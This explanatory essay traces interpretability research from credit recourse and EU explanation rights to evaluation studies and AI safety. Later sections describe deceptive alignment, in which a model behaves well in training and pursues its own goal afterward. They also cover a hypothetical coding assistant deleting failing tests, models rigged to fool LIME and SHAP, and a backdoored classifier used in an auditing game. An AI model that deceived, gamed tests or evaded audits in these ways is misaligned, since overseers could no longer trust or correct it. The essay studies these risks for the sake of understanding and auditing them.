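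Ustun and colleagues used their method to audit credit models. They measured the difficulty of recourse as the number of percentile points by which a person has to move at least one input. In one experiment they trained a model on 112,500 people and another on the same data without anyone under 35. Each model approved 10% of applicants. For young adults the median difficulty was 14 points under the first model and 66 under the second. In another experiment, adjusting a routine training setting barely changed a model's error rate but nearly doubled the median difficulty and left some people with no recourse. They traced this to an input recording whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan, and suggested that a lender could ask about recent defaults instead.

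The lists of changes that would get a particular person approved for a loan include some odd items. One 28-year-old's list included having one more payment between 60 and 89 days late, and another applicant's included getting a telephone. These changes would alter the model's decision without making either person better able to repay, as when borrowers in Lipton's example ask for higher credit limits. The lists describe the model accurately, so the fault lies partly in the model and partly with whoever decided which actions counted as feasible. The advice also becomes out of date if the lender retrains the model, and lenders may be reluctant to give it because a competitor with enough of these lists could copy the model.

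Recourse departed from interpretability as researchers had understood it, because it offered one of the practical benefits people hoped to get from explanations without explaining the model. Ustun and colleagues wrote that the actions they found for changing a prediction did not reflect the principal reasons for it and were not meant to reveal how the model worked. They applied the same idea to recidivism, arguing that a model that uses age and criminal history should let defendants change the prediction by clearing their record, because otherwise some would be labeled likely reoffenders only because of their age.

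### Testing for discrimination without explanations

Explanations were also supposed to show whether a decision was discriminatory, but the loan example shows how easily they can fail to. Its formula gives applicants three points for every year of age, so it favours older people. The lender can choose which counterfactual to send. If it sends the one about income, the letter will be accurate, but the applicant will never learn from it that her age counted against her.

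Wachter and colleagues acknowledged this limit. With distance measures like theirs, a counterfactual that changes a person's race is evidence that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged isn't evidence that race was irrelevant. A white law student who read only her own explanation would have had no sign that the network used race. Wachter and colleagues doubted that explaining individual decisions could help enforce fairness, and thought large-scale statistical analysis was probably the best way to find systematic bias. They also cited an experiment by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, in which relying mainly on inputs people considered fair made an algorithm less accurate and slightly more racist.

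Goodman and Flaxman trusted explanations more, but one of their simulations suggests that an explanation can sound neutral even when a lender treats two groups unequally. They generated data on 500 people at a time, white and non-white, all with a 95% chance of repaying a loan. The simulated lender approved applicants only if the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for their chance of repaying was above 90%. When non-white people made up less than 30% of the population, the lender had too few examples of them to be confident, so it refused them all and approved every white applicant. It could truthfully tell a refused applicant that its estimate for her was too uncertain, but comparing the two groups' approval rates would immediately reveal the problem.

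In one such test, which Baumann and Rumberger (2018) describe in *State of the Art in Fair ML*, an auditor changes only the sex in a woman's record to male and checks whether the model's output changes. The auditor doesn't need to see inside the model. However, the test would miss any penalty that the hiring model imposes on women through their months out of work, because sex is not one of that model's inputs. Ustun and colleagues found a similar effect in German credit data. They left sex out of the model and compared men and women with the same repayment outcome and similar predicted risk, but the effort needed to turn a denial into an approval still differed between the sexes.

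An auditor can catch indirect effects by comparing outcomes across whole groups. Suppose 100 men and 100 women who would all perform well apply through the hiring model, and it recommends 80 of the men and 60 of the women. The 20-point gap measures unfairness without explaining any single decision, which Doshi-Velez and Kim had expected to be possible once researchers could define fairness precisely. One weakness of this method is that a company rarely finds out how well the people it rejected would have performed. The gap also doesn't identify the input responsible, which anyone repairing the model has to find separately.

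### What EU law now requires

The legal dispute lasted until February 2025, when the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, rated her a poor risk. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", but the information it sent suggested that her credit standing was very good. It claimed that the rest was protected as a trade secret.

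The Court held that the GDPR gives people in CK's position "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system reached its result. It relied on Article 15, which repeats the phrase about meaningful information, and used Recital 71 to interpret it. A company cannot meet this duty by sending a complex formula or a description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough, and the system's complexity is no excuse. The judges added that the Austrian court might accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. Goodman and Flaxman were therefore right that the law would give people a right to an explanation, and the form the Court suggested is close to the one Wachter and colleagues had proposed.

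The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so the law in effect requires it to be faithful. The Austrian court had also asked whether CK must be able to check the explanation herself. Its expert thought she would need the formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year. The Court did not adopt these requirements. If a company says the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. CK may therefore have to rely on an official to tell her whether her explanation is true.

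Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a second right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including ones for recruitment and credit scoring. People seriously affected by the decision can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that are only partly automated.

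Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but people probably cannot use it yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026, left the article and its date unchanged, according to the final text published by the Council of the European Union (2026). But Article 86 covers only systems classified as high-risk, and the amendments postponed the rules that classify recruitment and credit systems that way until 2 December 2027. Systems already in use before that date will fall under the high-risk regime only if their design changes significantly afterwards, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), although operators of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Read literally, this would let a bank keep an old scoring system unchanged and owe no explanation under Article 86. The bank's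 customers would still have the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* noted that the Parliament and Council were still negotiating amendments to that regulation.

### Contesting a developer's account of its model

Lipton had asked in 2016 how anyone could show that an explanation was correct "and not merely appeasing". He thought a useful explanation of a contestable decision had to present clear reasoning based on falsifiable claims. It also had to come with a natural way to challenge those claims and change the decision if they were false. For years, the explanation CK received met neither requirement. "Equal weighting" was too vague for her to test, and even after an Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had broken the law, the enforcement authority accepted the company's original answer.

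The conditions also suit the accounts that developers publish after an AI model misbehaves, a kind of explanation Lipton did not discuss. Suppose a company reports that its coding assistant deleted failing tests because training had rewarded it for getting tests to pass. To meet the first condition, the company would have to state what it expects to happen if this is right. Versions of the model saved before that stage of training should delete tests less often, and a model retrained without the reward should rarely do it. The company would also have to publish how often the behaviour occurred and in what circumstances, because these models can act differently each time, so one failed attempt to reproduce an incident refutes very little. If the company blamed "conflicting goals" without saying which goals, or when they should conflict again, its account would fail the first condition.

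The second condition is harder to meet. A lender that accepts it was wrong can grant the loan. If an outside researcher shows that the earlier versions deleted tests just as often, the developer would have to withdraw its explanation and reconsider any repair based on it. By then, millions of people might already be using the repaired model. Someone other than the developer would need the power to require these steps.

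At present, an outsider would struggle even to begin. The decisive evidence is in the saved versions of the model, the training data and the records of what training rewarded, which companies have commercial and security reasons to keep private. Retraining a large model to test one claim could cost more than any university can afford. Legal standing is also a problem. CK could go to court because the company had processed her data and she had lost a contract as a result, but a model that deletes tests has not made a decision about anyone.

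Disclosure to an official who can check, the Court's answer to trade secrets, would remove some of these obstacles. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act create something similar by letting the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, order companies to give it access to their AI systems and explain them. The Office can also appoint independent experts to help. These powers cover most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. But they exist to enforce the Act, and nothing obliges the Office to investigate whether a company has correctly explained an incident. The Act's fines for misleading information apply to what companies tell regulators when asked, so they would not cover a misleading account that a company chose to publish.

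## How was an explanation to be tested, and what did the early tests find?

A regulator or court needs a way to tell whether a company's explanation is true or only sounds right. Researchers had not agreed on one when the European Parliament adopted the GDPR. Doshi-Velez and Kim observed in 2017 that evaluations of interpretability largely relied on the notion that "you'll know it when you see it". Some researchers showed that a system was useful in one application and concluded that it must be interpretable. Others declared that a type of model, such as a list of rules, was interpretable, and then looked for the best model of that type.

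### Three kinds of test

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three kinds of evaluation. The most realistic is application-grounded evaluation, in which the intended users do their real work. To test a system that explains its diagnoses, for example, researchers would have doctors diagnose patients with its help and count the errors. They also wanted the system's explanations compared with ones written by people, since an explanation could help a doctor and still be worse than a colleague's. This test gives the strongest evidence because it measures whether the explanation serves its purpose, but experts' time is expensive.

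In human-grounded evaluation, ordinary people do a simplified task. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested three experiments:

- **Forced choice.** People see two explanations and pick the better one.
- **Forward simulation.** People see an input and an explanation, and predict the model's output. In the hiring example, they might have to work out whether the model recommends an interview for someone with a test score of 7, four years of experience and no career gap. (It does, with a score of 5.4.)
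- **Counterfactual simulation.** People see an input, the output and an explanation, and say what would have to change to produce a different output. The applicant who scored 3.9 after a year out of work would have got an interview if her gap had lasted six months.

Forward simulation requires less than Lipton's simulatability, because people only have to predict the model's output and can ignore the calculations behind it. When the model is wrong, they have to predict its wrong answer.

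Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human subjects. Researchers choose a formal measure, such as the number of rules in a list, as a proxy for the quality of an explanation. As an example, Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, describe an experiment in which researchers masked the parts of handwritten digit images that an explanation method had marked as important, then measured how far the classifier's accuracy fell.

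Such tests cost little, but Doshi-Velez and Kim thought they were most appropriate after experiments with people had validated the proxy. They made allowances for immature methods and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical. Until someone shows that people understand short lists of rules better than long ones, shortening a list is not evidence that it has become easier to understand. Similarly, human-grounded tests are useful only if the simplified task preserves what matters in the real one.

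Doshi-Velez and Kim also imagined a large table with a row for each real task and a column for each method, where each cell recorded how well people did the task with that method. One cell might show how much a decision tree with fewer than four levels helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30 in the United States. With enough cells filled in, software like that used to recommend films could look for hidden similarities between tasks and predict which method would suit a new one. They guessed that the important factors would include how much time people had, how expert they were, and whether they wanted to understand one decision or a general pattern. Preventing a medical error at the bedside and spotting abusive posts online might call for similar explanations, because both involve a quick decision about a single case.

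Filling in the table would be expensive, as they acknowledged, because every cell needed its own experiment in a real application. The best-known studies of the next few years were mostly human-grounded. They are still informative about proxies, because several measured both an easily measured proxy and something closer to the real goal in the same experiment.

### Predicting what a model will do

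Forward simulation, in which people predict a model's output, is hard to run fairly. A LIME explanation lists the words or facts that most influenced a prediction, but it also includes an estimate of the model's output, so a person can read the answer from it. People can also do well by working out the correct answer themselves, since a good model is usually right.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations helped people predict a model's output. Their 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples of a model's predictions and then predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. The explanations never covered the test inputs, so they couldn't give away the answers. The model was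 wrong on half of those inputs, so students couldn't predict its output just by working out the correct answer. In the counterfactual test, students saw an input with the model's output and predicted what the model would do with an edited version. This differs from the task Doshi-Velez and Kim had described, in which people find the edit themselves.

Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on two neural networks. One network predicted whether a film review was positive, and the other predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. Besides LIME, they used Anchor, which gives a rule that almost guarantees the prediction, and a prototype model, which points to a similar known case. "Decision boundary" explanations show a series of edits that would reverse the prediction, and "composite" explanations combine the other four. The table shows the change in students'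 accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw explanations. It groups the same 2,166 responses once by type of data and again by type of test.

| Method | Film reviews | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
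| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two results in bold were statistically significant, and even these are weak evidence. With 20 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, about one would be significant by chance if no method worked. The study was also small. The margin of error on LIME's 11.3 points was almost nine points either way, so the study may have missed real benefits from some of the other methods.

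In one of the failures, the network rated a review positive when it called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events", but negative after a computer replaced three of the words. LIME had listed all three among the five most important words, but gave them weights so small that nobody would have expected the changes to matter. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 responses to this item were correct.

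Students also rated how well each explanation showed why the model made its prediction. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more accurate predictions by the students. On film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 on the seven-point scale went with a change in students' accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Composite explanations were among the highest rated in both domains, but did not clearly improve students' predictions in either. These results are a problem for forced choice, which also relies on people's opinions of explanations. Simulation is still used, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies the counterfactual test to explanations of language models.

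### Catching a model's mistakes

People who can predict a model's output should be better at noticing when it is about to go wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited on Mechanical Turk. They estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. The researchers varied only how they presented the model, which used either two of the facts or all eight and had either visible or hidden weights. The two-fact model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

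In the first experiment, 1,250 people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. A comparison group had no model. People who could see the weights of the two-fact model were the best at guessing its predictions, but they followed its advice no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model with its weights hidden. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the people using it, so they would have done better to follow it more closely.

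The last two apartments were unusual. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's prediction. People who could see the weights could have worked out why the predicted price was too high, yet they corrected it less than those who could not see them. The second experiment, with 750 people and prices divided by ten, had the same result.

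In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of visible weights disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons for the disadvantage. People looking at a display full of numbers might overlook the unusual number of bathrooms. Those who had correctly guessed the model's inflated price might also have stuck close to it, in which case being good at simulation would have made them worse at correcting the model.

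A fourth experiment, with 800 people, did not ask participants to guess the model's output beforehand. Some participants also saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible weights again made people worse at correcting the price when they didn't see the message, but made no significant difference when they did. Since nobody had made a guess first, information overload is the more likely explanation.

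These experiments covered only one simple model, one subject area and people with no special training. But they are direct evidence that forward simulation can be a misleading proxy, because the presentation that made the model easiest to predict also made people worse at catching its largest errors.

### Experts who trusted the charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company each examine a model that predicted income from census records. Six used charts of a generalised additive model, the kind of model that Caruana, who also worked on this study, had built with colleagues for pneumonia. The other five used SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs, to explain a model made of many decision trees.

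The researchers had prepared six problems for them to find, based on interviews about everyday work. For example, they had changed the recorded age to 38 for a tenth of the people earning more than $50,000, so predicted income jumped at that age. Four of the 11 participants noticed something wrong. One participant who saw the jump wasn't sure why it was there, but said the explanation "clearly shows it" and that it made sense. Only one person realised that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category.

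On average they found 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any mention of confusion or suspicion. They rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools because they were publicly available and popular. The study shows that experts can confidently misread the charts, but it had no comparison group without tools, so it can't show that the charts made anyone worse at finding problems.

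Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged, so that the least important input appeared to be the most important. They were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but no less confident in the explanations and no less willing to deploy the model. About two thirds of all respondents rated the model highly for readiness to deploy.

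### Whether explanations improve joint decisions

Many earlier studies had found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. Gagan Bansal and his colleagues noticed that in nearly all of these studies, the AI was much more accurate than the people. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with the AI 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%. Explanations could improve the results simply by persuading people to agree with the AI, and the AI alone would have done better still.

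In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues, including LIME's co-creator Marco Tulio Ribeiro, looked for cases in which people and AI together did better than either alone. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering LSAT logic questions. They chose examples on which the AI and people were about equally accurate. On the reviews, participants earned a small payment for each correct decision and a bonus for scoring above 90%. The AI scored 84%, so nobody could earn the bonus by copying it.

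On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone. When they saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, they scored 89%, which was also higher than the AI's score alone. When LIME also highlighted the words that had influenced the AI, they scored 88%, which was not significantly different from 89%. Explanations did not significantly improve scores on the other tasks either.

The averages combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the answer was right and worse when it was wrong. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer in both cases. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, they raised both warranted and unwarranted trust.

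The researchers also tried highlights chosen by a person, and these did not improve accuracy significantly, which suggests that poor explanations do not fully account for the findings. For the LSAT questions, they condensed explanations of the correct answers from a preparation book and wrote supporting arguments for the wrong ones, so participants read a sensible argument even when the AI was wrong. These arguments had no connection with the AI's calculations, so the LSAT results are weak evidence of how people would respond to a faithful explanation. The beer reviews are a fairer test, because LIME at least approximates the model's behaviour.

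Bansal and colleagues tried to reduce blind trust by adding an argument for the other answer when the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Doubting the AI helped only if they then found the right answer themselves.

### Scrambling the network

Even in a well-designed experiment, people may be unable to tell that an explanation is misleading. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, therefore tested whether explanations depended on the model at all. Been Kim, who had proposed the three kinds of evaluation with Doshi-Velez, was a co-author. The test needed no participants. What a network has learned is in its weights, so an explanation of what it has learned should change when the weights change.

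The simplest saliency maps use gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. For a linear formula like the hiring model's, the gradients are just the weights, so if someone replaced the weights with random numbers, the explanation would change completely. The researchers checked whether the same was true of maps for deep image networks:

1. They made a saliency map for an image with the trained network.
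2. They replaced the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers and made the map again.
3. They did the same to the next layer, and continued towards the input until the whole network was random.
4. They compared each new map with the original, for example by checking whether the two ranked the pixels in a similar order.

They also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact, which shows whether a map depends on a particular layer.

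In a further test, the researchers shuffled the labels on the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a network on them. Such a network can memorise its training images but can't learn what a 3 looks like. If its saliency maps resemble those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps can't be showing what the correctly trained network learned about digits.

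Plain gradient maps changed substantially when the weights did, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, a method that puts a blurry highlight over the relevant part of an image. Guided Backpropagation works backwards through the network like an ordinary gradient but discards negative values on the way, which gives crisp outlines of objects. It failed the test because its maps stayed similar even after the whole network had changed, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM, also failed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the image tests with eight methods and found that every method that left the gradients unmodified responded to random weights.

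The failed methods could easily have won a forced-choice test. An edge detector, which traces the outlines in a photograph without using a network, also makes pictures that look like explanations. If a network labels a picture "bird" and the map traces a bird, a viewer will naturally assume that the network looked at the bird. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that the failed methods had done well on other measures.

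A good explanation must pass these tests, but passing them does not make an explanation good. A program that used a network's weights to generate random static would also pass, because new weights would produce new static. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the tests, which it described as basic checks, to systems that locate objects. But researchers sometimes conclude more than the tests can show. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that its maps changed when the weights did, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees".

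### Models built to mislead

The scrambling tests check for accidental failures, but a company that wants to hide something can also cause failures deliberately. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). Both methods work by running a model on altered copies of an input, and the copies often look unlike any real record. Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated by race or sex in decisions about real people but switched to a harmless rule when they detected a copy. LIME and SHAP then often reported the harmless rule.

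*Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) describes a method for retraining a network slightly so that its explanations change greatly while its accuracy stays almost the same. In the paper's example, a developer finds a bias in an income-prediction model and alters the explanations instead of removing the bias. A regulator who received only the altered model could not discover the bias from its explanations.

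Comparing outcomes across groups of real applicants would still expose the discrimination, because a model that applied its harmless rule to real people would no longer be discriminating. This is another reason for regulators to rely on statistics when they suspect bias.

### The dispute over attention

Many models used for language had a convenient explanation built in, their attention weights. A network with attention gives each word in a text a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and combines its internal representations of the words in those proportions. In many papers, researchers highlighted words according to their weights and treated the highlights as the reasons for the model's answer.

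In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued that this was often unjustified. They found that attention weights generally agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, including gradients. They also searched, one text at a time, for very different attention weights that would leave a trained model's output almost unchanged, and often found them. For example, a model that had called a review negative while attending mostly to "terrible" might have given the same answer while attending to "film". If so, they reasoned, the highlight on "terrible" could not be the explanation of the answer.

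Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected mainly that a network learns its attention weights together with all its other weights, so finding alternative weights for one text does not show that any trained model would use them. They instead trained whole new models to copy the original's predictions with attention as different as possible. This was harder than the search on single texts had suggested, and the difficulty varied by dataset.

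They also fixed a model's attention to be equal for every word. On some of the datasets the model did about as well as before, so attention was unnecessary there and those datasets could not show whether it explains a model's predictions. They then gave the original and alternative attention weights to a much simpler network that processed each word without its context. The original weights helped it more, which suggests that they contained real information about which words mattered.

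Much of the disagreement was about whether an explanation has to be the only possible one. Suppose one network rejects a job applicant because of her test score and another rejects her because of her career gap. The explanation of the first network can still be true even though the second network exists. Wiegreffe and Pinter were right about this, and their experiments undermined the general claim in Jain and Wallace's title. But the experiments did not show that attention weights are faithful, so anyone who wants to use the weights as an explanation still has to test them on the specific model and task.

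### Where explanations did help

The best example of a successful explanation in these studies comes from the researchers themselves. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose their unusual apartments by reading the model's weights, seeing how much a bathroom added to the predicted price, and working out which apartments the model would overprice. They wrote that this would have been harder with a black box. The visible weights distracted hurried participants but helped the researchers, who had time and were looking for a fault. This fits Doshi-Velez and Kim's guess that time and expertise would matter.

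The form of an explanation mattered too. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, people read the additive model's charts more accurately than those from SHAP, and with less effort. When the charts were scrambled, people using the additive model were also more suspicious of it. LIME clearly helped only with census records, where entries such as age and education mean much the same from one person to the next. It did not clearly help with film reviews, possibly because the effect of a word in a review depends more on the words around it.

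In one of the tasks set by Bansal and colleagues, people judged book reviews with an AI's help. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its reasons did 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. The researchers suggested that most of these mistakes were obvious to people, who may then have learned to rely on the AI less. Explanations that help only with obvious mistakes are of limited use, because people most need help with the mistakes they can't recognise.

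None of these studies tested an explanation on professionals doing their real work. Kaur's study came closest, but its data scientists used a dataset that the researchers had altered.

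## Why did researchers worried about misaligned AI take up interpretability?

The apartment-pricing model that people struggled to correct behaved the same way in the experiments as it would have for a real buyer. By 2019, some AI safety researchers worried that future models might behave well during testing and differently afterwards. Such a model would be misaligned, meaning it pursued aims its developers did not intend, and its test results would not show this.

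### Goals that nobody chose

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) set out the reasoning behind this worry in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They distinguished what a system is good at achieving from what, if anything, it searches for ways to achieve. A bottle cap is good at keeping water in a bottle, but its designer did the searching. Image classifiers generally don't search either. But a network could learn to search, for example by predicting the results of several plans and picking the one that scores highest by some internal standard. Hubinger and colleagues called such a network a mesa-optimiser and its internal standard the mesa-objective.

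Developers choose the objective used to score a network during training, but they don't choose the mesa-objective. Training keeps whatever has produced good scores so far. Hubinger and colleagues loosely compared this to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people have goals of their own, and some decide not to have children.

In their simplest example, an agent (a model that takes actions) learns to find the door in a maze. All the doors in training happen to be red, so two different objectives always give the same score:

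O_base = 1 if the agent reaches a door, and 0 otherwise

O_alt = 1 if the agent reaches something red, and 0 otherwise

The developers meant the agent to learn O_base, but they can't tell from its training scores whether it did. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects that aren't doors, an agent that had learned O_alt would navigate skilfully to a red object. This is goal misgeneralisation, the failure missing from Doshi-Velez and Kim's five scenarios. A tester who thinks of trying blue doors can discover this failure without looking inside the agent.

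Testing is much less useful against an agent that knows how its training works. Hubinger and colleagues imagined an agent on a grid of nine squares. The developers want it to go to corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B. The agent runs five times. The first two runs are training, and if it goes to B in either one, the training procedure changes its goal to A. Nobody changes its goal during the last three runs. The agent knows all this and wants to reach B in as many of the five runs as possible.

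| The agent's plan | Where it goes in runs 1 to 5 | Times it reaches B |
|---|---|---|
| Go to B immediately | B, A, A, A, A | 1 |
| Go to B in the second run | A, B, A, A, A | 1 |
| Wait until training ends | A, A, B, B, B | 3 |

A misaligned model could behave as its developers want during training and wait until afterward to pursue its own goal. Hubinger and colleagues called this possibility deceptive alignment. Waiting would be the model's best plan whenever more than one run remained after training, and a commercial model might have millions.

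During training, the agent that waits behaves exactly like an honest agent. Further tests would not expose it as long as it could recognise them as tests, because it would go to A in those too. Training on more varied situations might not help either. Hubinger and colleagues expected that enough variety would eventually force a model to represent what its developers wanted, but the model could store this as a fact about its circumstances and keep its own goal. The two agents would then differ only in how they chose their actions, so someone would have to examine their internal workings to tell them apart before deployment.

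The argument depends on several assumptions. Hubinger and colleagues listed three conditions for deceptive alignment: the model must have a goal that extends beyond the next adjustment to its weights, it must know roughly what its training rewards, and it must expect the threat of being changed to end. They admitted it was unclear what would give a model such a long-lasting goal. Knowledge of its training seemed easier to acquire. For example, a model that forecasts technology shares might need data about current AI, and it could use that data to work out its own situation. Developers could still catch a deceptive model with a test that it mistook for real use.

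Looking inside a model might not reveal a goal that behavioural tests miss. People would have to recognise the goal among the network's weights and activations, and Hubinger and colleagues thought the methods of 2019 were too limited to use for selecting safe models during training. They also worried that an inspection procedure might have to be better at finding problems inside a model than the model was at hiding them.

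### Olah's case for interpretability

Chris Olah, who led OpenAI's Clarity team, was more hopeful about the methods. He had worked at Google Brain and co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that Doshi-Velez and Kim had cited. Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2019), described Olah's thinking in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for safety research. Olah replied that the description was "pretty accurate", but gave much of the credit for the ideas to colleagues and to a separate intellectual community around Distill, an online journal.

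According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah saw four ways in which interpretability could help, and thought auditing was the most important. Developers would examine what a model had learned before deploying it. If they found a dangerous proxy for the intended goal, they could discard the model and train another. Olah's team wanted tools that would find such problems reliably, and measured its progress with an "auditing game". One researcher secretly modified a network, for example by making it label any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher received only the modified network and had to work out what had changed without looking at examples of its mistakes.

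Olah also hoped that engineers who understood their models would design them deliberately, instead of trying one technique after another until a benchmark score improved. He compared machine learning to building bridges by piling up wood. People who had only seen bridges built this way would not notice that nobody had analysed the structure until they saw a properly engineered one.

A third use of interpretability was to give a model feedback on how it reached its answers as well as on the answers, as teachers do when they ask students to show their work. Olah and his co-authors had already warned that a model trained this way might learn to look right in the interface without being right.

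The most speculative idea was to train a model to predict data, never let it act, and study its internals to find out what it had learned. The team called this microscope AI. Olah doubted that it could compete with AI systems that act for themselves. Daniel Filan, who later reviewed the post, used Go as a test case. Players had learned a lot from the moves of superhuman Go programs, but as far as he knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go from the programs' internals.

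Olah's hopes for auditing did not extend to models that actively try to deceive the tools, as a deceptively aligned model might. In 2019, the main practical case for interpretability therefore applied better to the agent that had learned to look for red things than to the one that waited for training to end.

Olah thought researchers could come to understand a network completely, which would leave fewer places to hide a goal. He imagined translating a network into code that people could read, even if the code was as long as the core of the Linux operating system. Gabriel Goh, a member of his team, commented under evhub's post that the team wanted a readable version that could replace the original network without any loss of accuracy, and had no interest in interpretable approximations.

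Olah also guessed that networks would become easier to understand as they improved, up to roughly human ability, after which their concepts would grow increasingly alien. He based this on finding clearer concepts in stronger image classifiers than in weaker ones. Filan thought this was weak evidence, and doubted that inspecting every neuron by hand would be feasible for larger models.

### Explanations for an auditor

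If the purpose of interpretability is to find hidden goals, its user changes from the doctor or the rejected job applicant to an auditor deciding whether anyone should use the model at all. Auditors are in some ways easier to help because, like the researchers who read the apartment-pricing model's weights, they have time and are looking for faults.

Auditing a model for dangerous goals is harder than explaining why the hiring company refused one applicant, because the auditor needs to know what the model might do in situations that nobody has tried. It is also harder to show that a model has no faults than to show that it has one. A few of LIME's pictures were enough to show that the husky classifier relied on snow, but if an auditor understands 80% of a network and finds nothing wrong, a dangerous goal could still be in the remaining 20%.

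Auditors also have to consider that the model may be misleading them. Earlier explanations had misled people either by accident or because someone had arranged it, as when Dylan Slack and colleagues built discriminatory models that could fool LIME. In the case Hubinger and colleagues described, the model would deceive its own developers too, so its account of its reasons is particularly weak evidence, however plausible it sounds.

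These concerns did not immediately replace the older ones, even among people interested in AI safety. *Interpretability in ML*, an overview posted on the forum LessWrong, relied heavily on Lipton and gave three reasons to care about interpretability: trust, safety and people's ability to contest decisions. It used "safety" to mean catching models that fail in new conditions or exploit badly specified objectives. Its reasons did not include catching models that deceive their developers.

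### From Distill to Anthropic

Olah had founded Distill because machine learning researchers built their careers on papers that beat benchmarks, which left few opportunities for people who wanted to study what networks had learned. The journal published interactive diagrams and explanatory articles, and looked enough like a conventional journal for other academics to cite it. Olah also hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already knew how to study complicated networks that nobody had designed.

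In 2017, Olah, Alex Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert published "Feature Visualization" in Distill. Feature visualisation adjusts an image until it activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. If the final image is full of curves, the neuron probably responds to curves. The image describes part of the network, whereas a saliency map describes the network's response to one photograph.

The next step was to work out how neurons produced these responses. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) introduced Circuits, a series of Distill articles, with three deliberately speculative claims: that networks consist of features people can understand, such as curves or floppy ears; that weights connect these features into circuits people can also understand; and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

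Their best-supported example was a family of neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that seemed to detect curves at different angles. They tested this in several ways:

- They generated images that activated the neurons strongly, and these images contained curves. So did the real photographs that activated them most.
- They drew artificial curves and varied the angle. Each neuron responded only near its own angle, and when they rotated a picture, one neuron's response faded as the next neuron's began.
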